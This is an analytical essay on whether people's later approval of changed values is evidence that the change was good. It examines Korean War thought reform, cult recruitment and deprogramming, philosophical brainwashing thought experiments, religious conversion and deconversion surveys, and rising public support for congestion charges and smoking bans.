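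Physical hardship does not seem to have caused people to change. Many of those who resisted most had lived in the worst conditions, and an angry, threatening interrogator tended to make a prisoner more stubborn. A calm official who offered leniency and convincingly explained that there was no other way out could be more effective. We therefore cannot judge how far pressure shaped someone's approval by how brutally their captors treated them.

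After release, people are still influenced by those around them. One priest Lifton studied went to Rome, where he lived among people who had always thought as he once did. He felt his former way of thinking and judging return, which made him rather uneasy. Schein and his colleagues predicted that former prisoners who were still undecided would settle their views through the friends they made at home. The prisoners' later rejection of Communism is good evidence that thought reform had not fixed their values permanently. It is weaker evidence about Communism itself, since Western friends and colleagues would have encouraged them to reject it.

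### Twenty-one soldiers who did not come home

During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, Chinese forces also tried to indoctrinate captured soldiers. Schein interviewed returning prisoners for the US Army and concluded that their captors controlled their behaviour skilfully but changed few of their beliefs. According to the Korean War Educator, a history website, 2,701 of the 7,140 American prisoners died in captivity, 4,418 returned and 21 refused to go home. Those 21 were about one in 210 of the survivors. One British marine also refused.

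Most of the 21 Americans eventually left China:

| What happened to them | Number |
|---|---|
| Returned to the United States by the end of 1958 | 10 |
| Returned to the United States between 1963 and 1966 | 5 |
| Moved to Belgium, Czechoslovakia or Poland | 3 |
| Died in China within months of arriving | 1 |
| Stayed in China for life | 1 |
| Later movements uncertain | 1 |

Some of the men had their own reasons for staying, although many Americans at the time assumed that only mental trickery could explain the refusals. Clarence Adams, a Black corporal from Memphis, said that he and the other African Americans in the group "wanted to escape the racism we had suffered in our own country", according to Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War*. He had also lectured fellow prisoners on Communism and would probably have faced prosecution at home. More than 14,000 prisoners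 from the Communist side also refused to go home, many of them Chinese who had once fought against the Communists, so refusing repatriation did not prove that a prisoner had been brainwashed.

Going home did not prove that a man had changed his mind either. Adams left China in 1966, when the Cultural Revolution was making life harder for Westerners. Richard Gordon reportedly kept supporting communism after returning to the United States. But Aaron Wilson, who returned to Louisiana, flew an American flag in his front yard in old age and told an interviewer that at seventeen he had not known what a great country the United States was.

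James Veneris, who stayed in China, is the best candidate for lasting approval. In an interview with Vietnam Veterans Against the War, he described growing up in a working-class family near Pittsburgh and being discouraged by jobs that paid as little as $3.50 a week, so he had his own reasons to find Communism attractive. In 1976 he toured the United States, praising friendship between the two countries, and then went back to China. The Los Angeles Times' *35 Years After His Capture, American Korean War Veteran Still Calls China Home* found him still living there in his sixties, despite personal tragedy and political upheavals. His 1976 visit let him compare the two countries, but by then he had spent more than twenty years in China and had children there, which would have given him reason to return whether or not he had been right to stay.

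### Guests at a workshop

In a 1989 preface, Lifton extended his account of thought reform to cults, by which he meant groups that worship a charismatic leader, use persuasion methods similar to thought reform and exploit their members. Many parents had already accused new religious movements of brainwashing their children. The Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, was a frequent target.

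The British sociologist Eileen Barker tested the accusation in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) by counting how many people resisted. Just over 1,000 people attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them did not join, and most of those who did left within two years, which implies that fewer than five of every 100 guests would still have been members by then. Barker concluded that the workshops could not have been irresistible. People who heard the same lectures responded in opposite ways, so much of the difference must have come from what the guests brought with them, including their hopes and beliefs.

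The American sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought his colleagues had dismissed the idea of brainwashing too quickly. In articles from the late 1990s, he argued that it explains why some committed members stay and was never meant to explain why people join. In his account, a group may persuade recruits by ordinary means and only later isolate some of them and break down their confidence, until leaving feels unbearable even to those who would otherwise want to go. Barker's figures on guests who went home are not evidence against this, because those guests had not yet been through the process.

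Barker and Zablocki each seem partly right. Barker's count refutes the popular idea that a weekend of lectures can turn anyone into a believer. But her totals would be the same whether the members who stayed were happy or were miserable and could not face leaving. The high turnover is evidence against Zablocki if he means that the church trapped most of its members, because most left. If he means that it trapped only a few, he needs a way to identify them other than the fact that they stayed. Otherwise he could explain any result by saying that those who left had escaped the process and those who stayed had not. Before knowing who would stay, researchers could record which members a group had isolated and pressured most, and then see whether those members stayed longer than equally enthusiastic members whom it had left alone.

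### The way out shapes the verdict too

People who have left a movement may be better judges of it, because they have known both lives and the group no longer controls what they say. The American sociologist Stuart Wright (1984) interviewed 45 people who had left three controversial movements by choice. About two-thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and only 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them. But feeling wiser doesn't imply approval, since people can also feel wiser after an experience they regret, such as losing their savings in a swindle.

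Other former members were much more likely to say they had been brainwashed. Some of them had gone through deprogramming, in which people hired by a member's family tried to argue the member out of the group, sometimes after abducting them. Trudy Solomon (1981) surveyed about 100 former members of the Unification Church and found that those who had more contact with deprogrammers and other opponents of cults relied more on brainwashing to explain their membership. James Lewis (1986) found a similar pattern in a survey of about 150 former members of various groups. Those who left without any counselling were the least hostile to their old group, and those whose families forced them through deprogramming were the most hostile.

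Deprogrammers may have taught people to see their past in this way. Lifton heard in the 1970s and 1980s that deprogrammers were using a chapter of his book on thought reform, and that cult leaders were studying the same chapter to show that it did not describe them. A young woman who spends a week hearing about brainwashing from people who want her to come home is given a new explanation of her time in the movement. The movement had also given her an explanation of her life before she joined, and she may sincerely accept each explanation in turn.

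But Lewis's comparison cannot show how much of the hostility deprogramming caused. Nobody randomly assigned former members to different ways of leaving, and parents may have been quickest to intervene when a group was treating their child worst. A survey of former members also leaves out people who returned to the group after deprogramming. And some groups did deceive recruits about who they were, so a deprogrammer who told their members this would have been correcting a mistake. We should therefore not discount former members' complaints merely because someone encouraged them to complain. It is better to ask what happened, for instance whether recruiters hid the group's name or what it did with members' money, because documents and other witnesses can confirm or refute that regardless of how the former member now feels.

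### Two philosophers with the same values

If a person sincerely approves of values that someone else imposed on her, it is not obvious what is wrong with the approval. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) isolates the problem with two imaginary philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she came to love philosophy through years of her own reflection. Beth is just as talented but works less because she also cares about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to instill Ann's values in Beth overnight, without Beth's knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she thinks it over, approves of her values just as fully.

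Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth is not, although nothing in their present outlook distinguishes them. His reason, roughly, is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to shape her own mind and left her with values she cannot practically give up. Harry Frankfurt and others disagree, holding that it matters whether a person now stands behind her desires, not how she came by them. Frankfurt's position is attractive because nobody chooses the upbringing that forms them, but it also gives the dean a surprisingly good defence, since Beth now stands behind her values.

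As with adaptive preferences, Beth's history matters less for whether her new values are good than for how much her approval counts as evidence that they are. Her approval is weak evidence because she would now be just as devoted to golf if the dean had wanted a golfer.

Real prisoners fall somewhere between Ann and Beth. The American who remembered the starving man used his own memory and conscience to criticise himself, so his captors had not bypassed his mind altogether. But they had decided what he would spend several years thinking about, and which conclusions would make his life easier. Mele's condition is easy to apply to overnight brainwashing, but much harder to apply to people arguing in a cell.

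In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed a test that a person could apply to herself. A desire is her own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on this rationally, without self-deception or anything blocking her reflection. In later work he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the value when she considered how she had acquired it. The Americans who turned against their new beliefs within a year of release would fail this test, while the few who kept their new concern for others and thought prison had helped them might pass.

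Beth might pass Christman's test too. If the brainwashers told her everything the next morning, she might be grateful that they saved her ten years of indecision, since she now thinks hardly anything matters as much as philosophy. A careful dean would have ensured this by having them implant a relaxed attitude to brainwashing along with the love of work. Christman can reply that such an attitude interferes with her reflection. But to know that, we have to ask how she acquired the standards she reflects with. If we put those standards to the same test, the brainwashers could have prepared her for that as well. Otherwise we have to decide for ourselves which influences spoil reflection, and Beth will not agree with our list. We could ask what she would have said the day before she was brainwashed, but then we would be letting her earlier self decide.

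We might still expose Beth by asking whether the dean would have been entitled to turn Ann into a golfer by the same method. If she is horrified, she approves of what the brainwashers gave her but not of what they do in general, which puts her in the position of Rawls's two believers. If she says it would have been fine because Ann would have been just as pleased with golf, she has conceded that her own pleasure is no evidence either.

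## Do converts and those who leave a religion approve equally?

Rawls imagined two believers exchanging creeds, but many real people move between religion and unbelief, in both directions. Some convert, and others leave the faith they grew up in, which researchers call *deconversion*. People in both groups often say they were mistaken before and now see clearly. If the two groups approve of their changes equally often, we cannot use approval to tell which direction is right.

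Converts and those who leave a religion might approve equally because of self-ratification, with each group praising whatever it ended up with. But they might also approve equally because people choose what suits them. A lonely widower may be better off for joining a parish, and a woman whose pastor told her to stay with a violent husband may be better off for leaving one. This would explain why different lives suit different people, but not why they disagree about whether God exists, since that answer is the same for everyone.

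### How converts and leavers retell their past

Warburg notes in *Theorising conversion* that most evidence about religious change comes from stories people tell afterwards, because outsiders seldom record a conversion as it happens. The sociologist James Beckford argued in 1978 that Jehovah's Witnesses' conversion stories follow a pattern. Their movement teaches that people reach the truth gradually, through study, so converts tend to describe patient study rather than a sudden revelation. Warburg calls Beckford's conclusion a much needed warning against trusting converts' accounts uncritically.

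Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, listened to converts to a Buddhist movement and found four habits in how they talked. Converts retold their past in light of the new belief, used one scheme to explain almost everything, resisted comparing their belief with other people's, and took on the role of convert in the rest of their lives. A man who once blamed bad luck for losing his job might now say that losing it led him to the movement. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, asks how such a story can explain a conversion if the convert tells it in terms the conversion supplied.

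Tests given before conversion suggest that converts do misremember what they used to be like. In a 2011 study by Halama and Lačná, converts and people close to them recalled what the converts had been like before. By these accounts, the converts had become more stable, outgoing, agreeable and conscientious. Hui, Cheung and colleagues instead tested 455 non-Christians in Hong Kong and Macau before any of them converted (*In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*). About three years later, 46 had become Christians, and their personalities had changed no more than other people's. But they now valued tradition and benevolence more and achievement less. A 1999 review by Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo also concluded that conversion can change people's goals and sense of identity while hardly changing their basic personality.

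People who leave a religion may retell their past in the same way. A former Jehovah's Witness might call her childhood meetings indoctrination, blame the elders for everything that went wrong, object when someone compares atheism to a religion, and introduce herself as an ex-Witness. In *Cavorting with the Devil*, Holden found that scholars had written little about why Witnesses leave, while former members had published many autobiographies about their years of turmoil. These books probably underrepresent people who drifted away and rarely think about the religion, since they are unlikely to write one.

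Larger surveys also contain hints of retelling. For the Pew Research Center report *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) asked people about their childhood experience of religion. Among people raised Catholic, 73% of those who are still Catholic remember it as mostly positive, compared with 56% of those who are now Protestant and 26% of those who now have no religion. Bad experiences may have driven people away, but Alper and colleagues warn that people who leave may also look back more harshly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask children about church while they still go, and ask them again as adults.

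An interviewer can also encourage a neat story. Heinz Streib's team at Bielefeld University interviewed people in the United States and Germany who had recently left a religious group, and began by asking what had happened in their lives "before and after this change". The question is natural, but it divides a life into before and after, as a convert's testimony does.

### Different questions for different people

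Pew's survey of 8,937 American adults allows one fair comparison, because everyone who had left their childhood religion rated the same twelve reasons. These are the shares of former Catholics who called a reason extremely or very important:

| Reason for leaving | Now Protestant | Now no religion |
|---|---|---|
| Spiritual needs not met | 52% | 26% |
| Felt called to a new faith | 49% | 4% |
| Stopped believing the teachings | 34% | 52% |
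| Scandals involving clergy or leaders | 30% | 44% |
| Religion not important in their life | 20% | 45% |

Each group tends to give reasons that fit its new beliefs. A Protestant can say that God called her, but an atheist who said so would be contradicting himself. These reasons may well be accurate, but we would see much the same pattern if people had forgotten why they left and inferred their reasons from what they believe now.

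Pew asked converts and leavers different questions. Those who grew up without a religion and joined one rated reasons for belonging, and 61% said that believing its teachings was important. Former Protestants and Catholics with no religion rated reasons for *not* belonging, and 67% said that they question a lot of religion's teachings. These answers are not exact opposites, because someone can question a teaching and still half believe it. The report gives no figures for regret in either group, so we cannot tell even from this large survey whether they approve equally.

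People who leave a religion also don't always reject the beliefs that converts adopt. Only 36% of Americans with no religion said that not believing in God was an important reason for having none. The John Templeton Foundation's *Faith Journeys Are Fluid* describes Werner, a 79-year-old who has left several religious groups and feels liberated from institutional religion, but still believes in a benevolent God. He and a new Christian could both be right about God and disagree only about churches.

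Some questionnaires favour one side. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* measured leaving partly by how far teenagers agreed with statements such as "I have begun to experience emptiness in my religious life". A teenager who leaves with relief may therefore count as less deconverted than one who leaves with sorrow. In *Turning toward or away from God*, a study of religious devotion during the COVID-19 pandemic, both groups answered the same questions. People who had become more devout reported more gratitude than those who had become less devout. But religions teach people to value gratitude, and a leaver might have preferred a question about independence.

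### Does either group end up better off?

Well-being is a poor substitute for approval, since people can be glad of a painful change, but researchers have measured it the same way in converts and in people who leave a religion. In *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024) followed 181 people who became Christians and 450 who stopped being Christians through eleven rounds of a Dutch survey, and found no change in well-being in either group. If some of these people say the change made them happier, their own earlier answers, on average, do little to support that.

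The Hong Kong studies suggest a difference. Converts' stress and anxiety fell more than other people's, but converts had started out more anxious than comparable non-believers, and people who start at a bad time often improve whatever they do. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) followed 632 Protestants, 188 of whom left their faith within three years. About half of the leavers improved at first and about half got worse. According to The Psychologist, the researchers concluded that leaving is not "merely a reversal" of conversion.

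That may be right, but the two studies used different methods. The researchers looked for separate patterns among the leavers but averaged the converts' symptoms, which could hide people who got worse. With only 46 converts, they could hardly have divided them into smaller groups. Converts do seem to vary, since *Religiosity and Mental Health* found a higher risk of poor mental health among those who thought of God as distant.

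The leavers' values also seem to have changed early. Before they left, their beliefs and values already resembled those of non-believers, and in most respects they changed no more afterwards than those of Christians who stayed. Leaving cannot have produced values that people already had, so a leaver's approval of leaving is not just an effect of having left. The self-ratification problem applies instead to the slower loss of faith that came first. We cannot tell whether the converts' values changed before or after conversion, because the researchers measured them only at the beginning and end of the study.

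Reini, Kolk and Saarela (2025), in *Religious switching and mental disorders in young adulthood*, used Finnish registers covering about a million young adults rather than self-reports. They counted the first time each person took sick leave long enough to qualify for a state allowance because of a mental disorder. Compared with Lutherans who had not switched, the rate was 54% higher among people who had left the Lutheran church for no religion, and 53% higher among people who had joined it from no religion.

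This near-perfect symmetry is misleading, because Finns who had no religion and never joined one already had a sick-leave rate 44% above that of the Lutherans. The leavers' rate was 54% higher than that of people who stayed Lutheran, but the joiners' rate was only about 6% higher than that of people who stayed non-religious. Neither figure shows that switching made anyone ill, because sick leave rose more steeply before the switch than after it. Many Finns also belong to the church without believing much of what it teaches, so someone can leave it without much change in values.

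### People who go back

Pew identifies switchers by comparing the religion people grew up in with the one they have now. A woman who grew up Catholic, spent twenty years as an atheist and returned to Mass therefore counts as never having switched, as does a man who grew up without religion, joined a church and later left it. People who regret a change are more likely than others to reverse it, so leaving them out makes approval look higher.

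Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people leave a religion and 100 join one. Forty of the leavers regret it and go back, and ten of the joiners regret it and drop out. Of the 60 who stay out, 54 approve of having left, and of the 90 who stay in, 81 approve of having joined. A survey of only those who stayed out or stayed in would find 90% approval in both groups, but the approval rates among everyone who left or joined are 54% and 81%. With different figures, the leavers could just as easily have the higher rate.

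People who return to a religion do not always regret having left. *Tides of Religion*, from Brigham Young University, which the Latter-day Saints sponsor, reports that marriage, parenthood and having school-aged children make people more likely to return. A father who wants a Sunday school for his daughter may still think he was right to leave at twenty. Other people are never counted as switchers because they hide their change of belief. A minister who has lost his faith but needs his salary may still call himself a Protestant, and a convert with scornful friends may tell an interviewer that she has no religion.

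Mill's test would have us count the people who have known both lives. In Pew's figures, 20% of American adults have left a religion for none and only 3% have gone the other way, but that is largely because far more people grow up with a religion than without one. It is fairer to compare the share of each group that switches, and this depends heavily on the generation:

| | Aged 65 and over | Under 30 | All adults |
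|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up in a religion, now have none | 13% | 35% | about 23% |
| Grew up with no religion, now have one | 46% | 20% | 26% |

Among adults as a whole, people raised without a religion and people raised with one are about equally likely to have switched. But among older Americans, those raised without a religion were much more likely to switch, while among younger Americans, those raised with one were. Older people have had longer to change, which should raise their rates of both joining and leaving, yet they are much less likely than younger people to have left. The case for God's existence can hardly have reversed in fifty years, so the society around people probably has a considerable influence on whether they join or leave a religion.

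### Grace and evidence

A believer need not be troubled by any of these counts, because conversion can be compared to recovering sight, as in the line "was blind, but now I see" from the hymn "Amazing Grace". On this view, disagreement from people who still can't see doesn't count against the change. The change does cause the convert's approval, but only by letting the convert see what is good, as a cataract operation lets a patient admire a view. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives a more formal version, in which people have a natural sense of God that sin has damaged and the Holy Spirit repairs.

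The New Testament also explains why people leave. In the parable of the sower, some people receive the word with joy but have no root, and fall away when trouble comes. The First Letter of John goes further, saying of people who had left the community that "they went out from us, but they were not of us". If so, they never really knew the believer's life and cannot judge it competently.

The leaver appeals to evidence she thinks anyone can examine, such as unanswered prayers, contradictions in scripture, and rival religions whose converts are all equally sure. She can explain why people convert, too. Sigmund Freud argued in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927) that religious beliefs fulfil a childlike wish for protection, and the anxiety of people in Hong Kong who later converted would fit that. She may also say that a convert who grew up without thinking about religion never understood the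 case against it, so *he* is the one who has known only one side.

Records support part of what leavers say about themselves. Bleidorn and colleagues found that leavers' religious belief was already declining before they left. People approaching conversion attended services and prayed more but did not believe in God more firmly, possibly because some of them already believed. But not everyone leaves because of evidence. In Pew's survey, 42% of people who had left their childhood religion for none said that gradually drifting away was an important reason, and a person can drift without weighing any arguments.

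The comparison with sight also has a gap. A blind man can test whether someone else sees by asking him to cross a cluttered room without touching the furniture. Christians have a similar test, since Jesus tells his followers to know false prophets by their fruits. The Hong Kong converts came to rate benevolence as more important, but the researchers did not observe whether they treated anyone better.

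Taylor and MacIntyre would favour the side that can explain the other's mistakes without being open to a similar explanation itself, but here each side can explain the other's. Orbiter's *The Psychological Effects of Losing Your Religion* suggests that a devout person would expect leavers to become distressed and isolated, and a firm atheist would expect them to thrive. Both were partly right about the Hong Kong leavers. The believer can say that the contented ones have stopped noticing what they lost, and the atheist can say that the unhappy ones miss their friends. Neither will learn much from the result unless they commit beforehand to what would count against their view.

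They might get further with complaints that people on every side can recognise. Many former Catholics said clergy scandals were an important reason they left, whether they became Protestant or gave up religion. A Catholic who stayed can share that complaint, because she already believed that priests should not harm the people in their care.

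## Why does public support rise after a law takes effect?

Whole populations can come to approve of changes they once opposed. A government brings in an unpopular law, and a few years later polls show that most people want to keep it. People might come to accept a bad law in the same way, so their later support doesn't prove that the law was good. Politicians may still take it as proof, or count on winning voters over later when they bring in an unpopular law.

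### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers one or two euros to cross the boundary of the inner city on weekdays. This was a seven-month trial, to be followed by a referendum. The mayor had promised there would be no such charge, but the Green party demanded the trial in return for supporting the national government. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charge. These are the shares in favour, leaving out people who didn't know:

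| When | Would vote for the charge |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | 65% |
| 2011 | 68% |

Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge in September 2006. By 2013 no political party wanted to abolish it.

Seeing the queues shrink does not seem to fully explain why support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose, because Eliasson found that beliefs about the charge's effects changed much less than support did. Slightly more people thought it reduced congestion once it had started, but by 2011 such beliefs had fallen back to about their 2004 level while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid, support rose from 15% to 53%. T&E's *Stockholm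 votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, from a European group that campaigns for cleaner transport, instead emphasizes visible results, quoting the group's director as saying that a trial changes opinions by showing people the benefits.

Like the students who changed their minds about busing, many people forgot they had ever thought differently. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year. A year later, when researchers asked about 2006 again, only 13% said so, although the share of people intending to vote yes had risen by 19 percentage points.

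Eliasson thinks people began to see the charge as a different kind of issue, though he admits this explanation is partly speculative. Before the trial, people argued about it in moral terms, over a broken promise and the evils of driving, and support fell most among those who did not expect to pay. After the referendum, politicians agreed to spend the money on a new motorway, and people came to see the charge as an ordinary technical measure, like a bus fare.

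### What each explanation predicts

Support could rise for several reasons, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| People learn that the effects are good | Support rises along with belief in the benefits |
| People rationalise what they cannot change | Support rises quickly, even among people who lose by the law, and most when repeal is unlikely |
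| People prefer whatever is already in place | The same people oppose introducing the law and later oppose removing it |
| People follow what they think others believe | Views about what most people think change first |
| Opponents move away or fall silent | Polls change, but few individuals really change their minds |

Only the first explanation makes rising support good evidence for the law.

Opponents moving away cannot explain much of Stockholm's early rise, because support jumped by 19 points within months. Opponents hiding their views by answering "don't know" cannot explain most of the rise either. Between 2005 and 2011, the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose from 30% to 57%, while the share who didn't know rose only from 10% to 15%. If all five extra points came from hidden opponents, support in 2011 among those with an opinion would have been 64% instead of 68%. Some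 opponents might have lied to the interviewers, but the secret ballot in 2006 gave almost the same result as that year's survey.

Stockholm's congestion charge itself probably changed people's opinions. Attitudes there had once resembled those in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, but Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues (2014, *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability*) later found much higher support in Stockholm, even after allowing for other differences between the cities.

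It is less clear that people were rationalising something they couldn't change, because the charge was only a trial and voters knew they would soon have a chance to end it. The city had stopped the charge before the vote, so a voter who preferred things as they were that day would have voted no. People may instead have been attached to the charge because they had just got used to it.

### Gothenburg's charge

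Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013, partly to pay for transport projects that included a railway tunnel under the city. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, tried to separate the possible reasons for the change in opinion. They surveyed residents by post two months before the charge began and ten months after. Support rose from 33% to 50%, again leaving out people who didn't know.

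The surveys asked how much people drove, what they thought the charge did, and what they thought about taxes, the environment and inequality. The researchers could then estimate how much of the rise each factor explained:

| Possible reason | Share of the rise |
|---|---|
| Benefits larger than expected | none |
| Drawbacks smaller than feared | at most 9% |
| Better public transport | about 2% |
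| Changes in related attitudes | about 11% |
| Status quo bias, a preference for whatever is in place | more than two-thirds |

People's belief in the benefits fell after the congestion charge began. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) likewise concluded from data on four cities that support rises mainly because people accept the existing situation.

The researchers did not measure status quo bias directly. They used the term for whatever part of the rise their other factors did not explain, so it could include rationalisation, a wish to agree with the neighbours, or relief that the argument was over. The estimate is good evidence against the simple explanation based on learning, but much weaker evidence for any one alternative. The researchers also questioned different people in each survey, so they could not track changes in individuals' views.

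Gothenburg also shows that a preference for the status quo has limits. In a September 2014 referendum, 55% to 57% of voters (sources differ) opposed the charge, but the city council kept it. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that support had fallen again by March 2016, after the city raised the charge to bring in more money. Growing dislike of the railway tunnel may have contributed.

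### New York's rise from a low point

New York began charging most drivers $9 a day to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. Newsmax's *Poll* (2025) reports the first two rounds of polling by Siena College below, and Siena College (2025) gives the two later statewide results:

| Date | City voters for and against | State voters for and against |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 32% and 56% | 29% and 51% |
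| March 2025 | 42% and 35% | 33% and 40% |
| May 2025 | | 39% and 41% |
| June 2025 | | 37% and 44% |

In June, more city voters still wanted to keep the toll than end it. But statewide support had slipped a little, so it did not rise steadily even in the first six months.

Much of the early rise was a return to earlier levels of support. Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018) reported that about 40% of city voters supported the idea in repeated polls. Support in the city was about the same in March 2025, at 42%. Statewide support had reached 52% in January 2019, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019), well above any of the later figures in the table. Pollsters did not always ask the same question, but the comparison shows that the size of the rise depends heavily on the starting date. Stockholm's support rose by 19 points from 2005 to 2006, but by only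 10 from 2004 to 2006.

Support for these charges often falls just before they begin, perhaps because the costs seem close and nobody has felt any benefit yet. If we compare opinion after a law takes effect only with that low point, we will overestimate how much people have changed.

The March question also mentioned President Trump's attempt to end the toll (Streetsblog NYC, *Siena Poll*, 2025). A voter who disliked both Trump and the toll might have said to keep the toll.

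In another poll, by Morning Consult, people who drove into the zone at least a few times a week supported the toll by 66% to 32%, according to TollRoadsNews' *Poll Shows Most New Yorkers Now Support Congestion Pricing*. They may have learned that their journeys were quicker. But some people stop driving because of a toll, and they would no longer count as frequent drivers. The group would keep a plumber who finds the saved time worth $9, for example, but lose a cleaner who can't afford the toll.

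### Attitudes that changed within days

When support for a congestion charge rises, it is hard to tell whether people have learned from its effects or are rationalising it, because traffic changes almost as soon as the charge begins. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin reduced this problem by questioning people in the few days before and after an expected change, when they had learned little about its effects.

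She studied three changes. San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles on city property, and residents viewed the ban more favourably just after it began than just before. Ontario banned smoking in places such as parks and restaurant patios, and smokers questioned afterwards remembered having done less of their smoking there, which would have made the ban seem to take less away from them. In the third study, Americans viewed Donald Trump more favourably just after he became president in January 2017 than just before.

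People had known for weeks or months that each change was coming, so the news cannot explain the timing. Departures are also an unlikely explanation, because few opponents could have moved away in a few days. The results suggest that people find a new situation easier to accept once they are living in it.

But these were early reactions, and news coverage also changes around the day a law begins or a president takes office. A small rise in the first week could disappear within a month. Laurin's studies show that acceptance can begin before people have much evidence, but not how much of Stockholm's five-year rise began that way.

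### Smokers who came to support smoking bans

Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs and restaurants, in March 2004. In a study published in 2006, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed smokers there a few months before the ban and again about nine months after it started. The share who supported a complete ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, and in restaurants from 45% to 77%. Support rose much less among smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet.

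When Scotland introduced its own smoking ban in 2006, a year before England, smokers' support generally rose more there than in the rest of the United Kingdom. These comparisons make it unlikely that attitudes were simply changing everywhere at once. They also come close to a comparison across outcomes, because similar smokers lived under different laws at the same time.

Smokers have a reason to dislike a ban, so their approval seems more impressive than that of non-smokers. But they may also have learned that the ban helps them quit. Many smokers want to give up, and 46% of the smokers in the Irish study said the law had made them more likely to do so. A smoker who had always wanted to stop could recognise this as a benefit without acquiring any new value.

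But rationalisation would produce approval too. A man who has to smoke outside in the rain may decide that he always disliked the smell of a smoky pub. Researchers could test this by asking smokers before a ban how much the smell bothers them, asking the same smokers afterwards how much it used to bother them, and comparing the answers.

After the ban, 83% of the Irish smokers called the law a good or very good thing, but only 46% supported a complete ban in pubs. A politician could give very different impressions of how much smokers' views had changed by choosing which number to quote.

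### Same-sex marriage and what other people think

Same-sex marriage involves people's moral values more directly than a road toll does. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied whether a court ruling could change those values or only people's beliefs about what others think.

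In an experiment, researchers told some participants that the US Supreme Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage and others that it would probably rule against it. Those told to expect a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes were no different. The researchers also surveyed people repeatedly before and after the Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought public support was greater, but they had not become more supportive themselves.

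Eugene Ofosu and colleagues found a different pattern in a 2019 study of about a million people who took online bias tests between 2005 and 2016. Bias against gay people was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell roughly twice as fast after they did. But in the 15 states that had same-sex marriage only because of the national ruling, bias rose afterwards.

The two studies can both be right. Tankard and Paluck looked for changes over months, while Ofosu and colleagues looked over years and measured feelings about gay people more than opinions about marriage. People might first notice that others approve and change their own views much later. The results may also differ because the website tests relied on volunteers, who may not have been typical.

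States did not legalise same-sex marriage at random. Where more gay people had come out to their families, legalisation might have come sooner and bias might also have fallen faster. The law could then have coincided with the faster fall in bias without causing all of it.

The rise in bias in the 15 remaining states is hard to explain if people simply rationalise whatever they can't change, because the Supreme Court's ruling was harder for them to undo than a state law would have been. People may be less willing to accept a decision when they feel outsiders forced it on them. This may also help explain Stockholm, where support kept rising after local voters had approved the charge.

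### Laws that did not survive

Public support does not always rise after a law takes effect, and a list of familiar laws can leave out those that failed to gain it. The United States banned alcoholic drinks in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. Britain's poll tax, a local tax that charged most adults in an area the same amount, led to riots in 1990, and the government replaced it three years later. In 2008 California's highest court legalised same-sex marriage, and voters banned it again within six months.

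Voters reject some laws before they can take effect and gain support. T&E points out that Edinburgh held its vote on a congestion charge before any charge was in place, and a clear majority rejected it. Support might have grown later, as it did in Stockholm, or it might not have.

Suppose 100 cities adopt a new toll. Support rises in 60 of them and falls in 40, and 30 of those 40 repeal the toll. A researcher who later studies only the cities that still have the toll would find that support had risen in 60 out of 70, or 86%. She might conclude that support almost always rises after a toll takes effect, although it rose in only 60% of the cities that adopted one.

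Even a law that survives can lose support. Börjesson (2017), in *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges*, calls public support "unstable" and reports that it fell after both Swedish cities revised their charges. She suggests that people may have lost trust in the system or come to see it as just another tax. In the United States, Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, then fell to 68% in 2025, with a much larger fall among Republicans.

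Most of the rise in support that Gallup measured came before the 2015 ruling, and support had already reached 60% by then. Comparing support before and after a law can make a change that had been going on for years look like the law's effect. To estimate the law's effect, we need to know whether opinion changed faster than it would have without the law.

### Liking a policy and changing a value

A driver in Gothenburg who came to support the charge need not have changed what he cares about. He may have wanted short journeys, clean air and low taxes all along. If people had acquired new values, we would expect their answers to other survey questions to change too. Before the charge began, 69% of people surveyed there wanted the government to do more to reduce differences between rich and poor, and 71% did afterwards. Their views on whether airlines should charge more at busy times also hardly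 changed.

These cases are therefore better evidence about approval than about self-ratification. People can judge a toll by standards they held before it existed and still view it more favourably because they are used to it. If they are attached to existing policies without good reason, they might be attached to existing values in the same way. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test can help expose an unjustified attachment to a policy, but it is less useful for exposing one to values.

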